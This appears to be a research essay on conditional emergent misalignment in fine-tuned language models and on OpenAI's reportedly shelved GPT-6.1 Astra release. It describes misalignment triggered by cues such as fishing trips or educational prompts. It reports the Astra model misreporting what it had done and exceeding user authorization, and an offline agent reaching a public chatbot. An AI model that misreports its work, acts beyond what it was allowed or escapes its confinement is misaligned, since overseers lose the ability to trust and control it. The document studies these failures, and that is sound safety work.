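In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. A person could have found this condition in the data, since fish distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. But a Python template has nothing to do with whether an answer should be honest or kind, and a model that had learned good conduct as a general concept would ignore it.

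Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Studies that use this control to measure a concept's boundary should therefore test models with and without such cues in the prompt.

These models are large, so size evidently doesn't stop a model from tying what it learns to the format of its training examples. The remedies still help, often eliminating misalignment on ordinary prompts and reducing it on prompts with cues. The misalignment that remained after inoculation was also weaker when the training replies came from the model itself or included reasoning. But a model that passes a standard test may have learned to behave well only on some kinds of prompts, and developers can only detect this by testing it with prompts that resemble the bad training data.

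### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the simplest version of the optimistic argument, in which each more capable model is also better aligned. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 for difficult tasks with little human help, but shelved it in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what the user had authorized without asking.

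NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had also improved in one respect, becoming less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The two changes may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorized actions. If training rewarded the model for overcoming obstacles, it may have learned to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, and so to persist in cases where a person would stop and ask.

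But this is only one possible explanation. The press reports don't give the model's size or the changes in its training, so comparing it with its predecessor can't isolate the role of abstraction from other causes. The model may also have a good concept of authorization that influences its behavior too little, because training rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than respecting authorization. In that case, the problem would lie in the rewards, not in how abstractly the model generalizes.

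Persistence could raise the failure rate by itself. Suppose a model exceeds its authorization in 0.1% of its steps. It has about a 2% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps, and about a 39% chance in 500. A model that keeps working longer would then look much less careful, even though its behavior at each step was the same.

OpenAI's other recent incidents don't necessarily add to the evidence about this model either. In the September 20 incident, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot, but OpenAI says the agent ran on a different model. To test the role of abstraction, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model on the same data. They could then give each size pairs of tasks that take the same number of steps and differ only in whether the user has granted permission.
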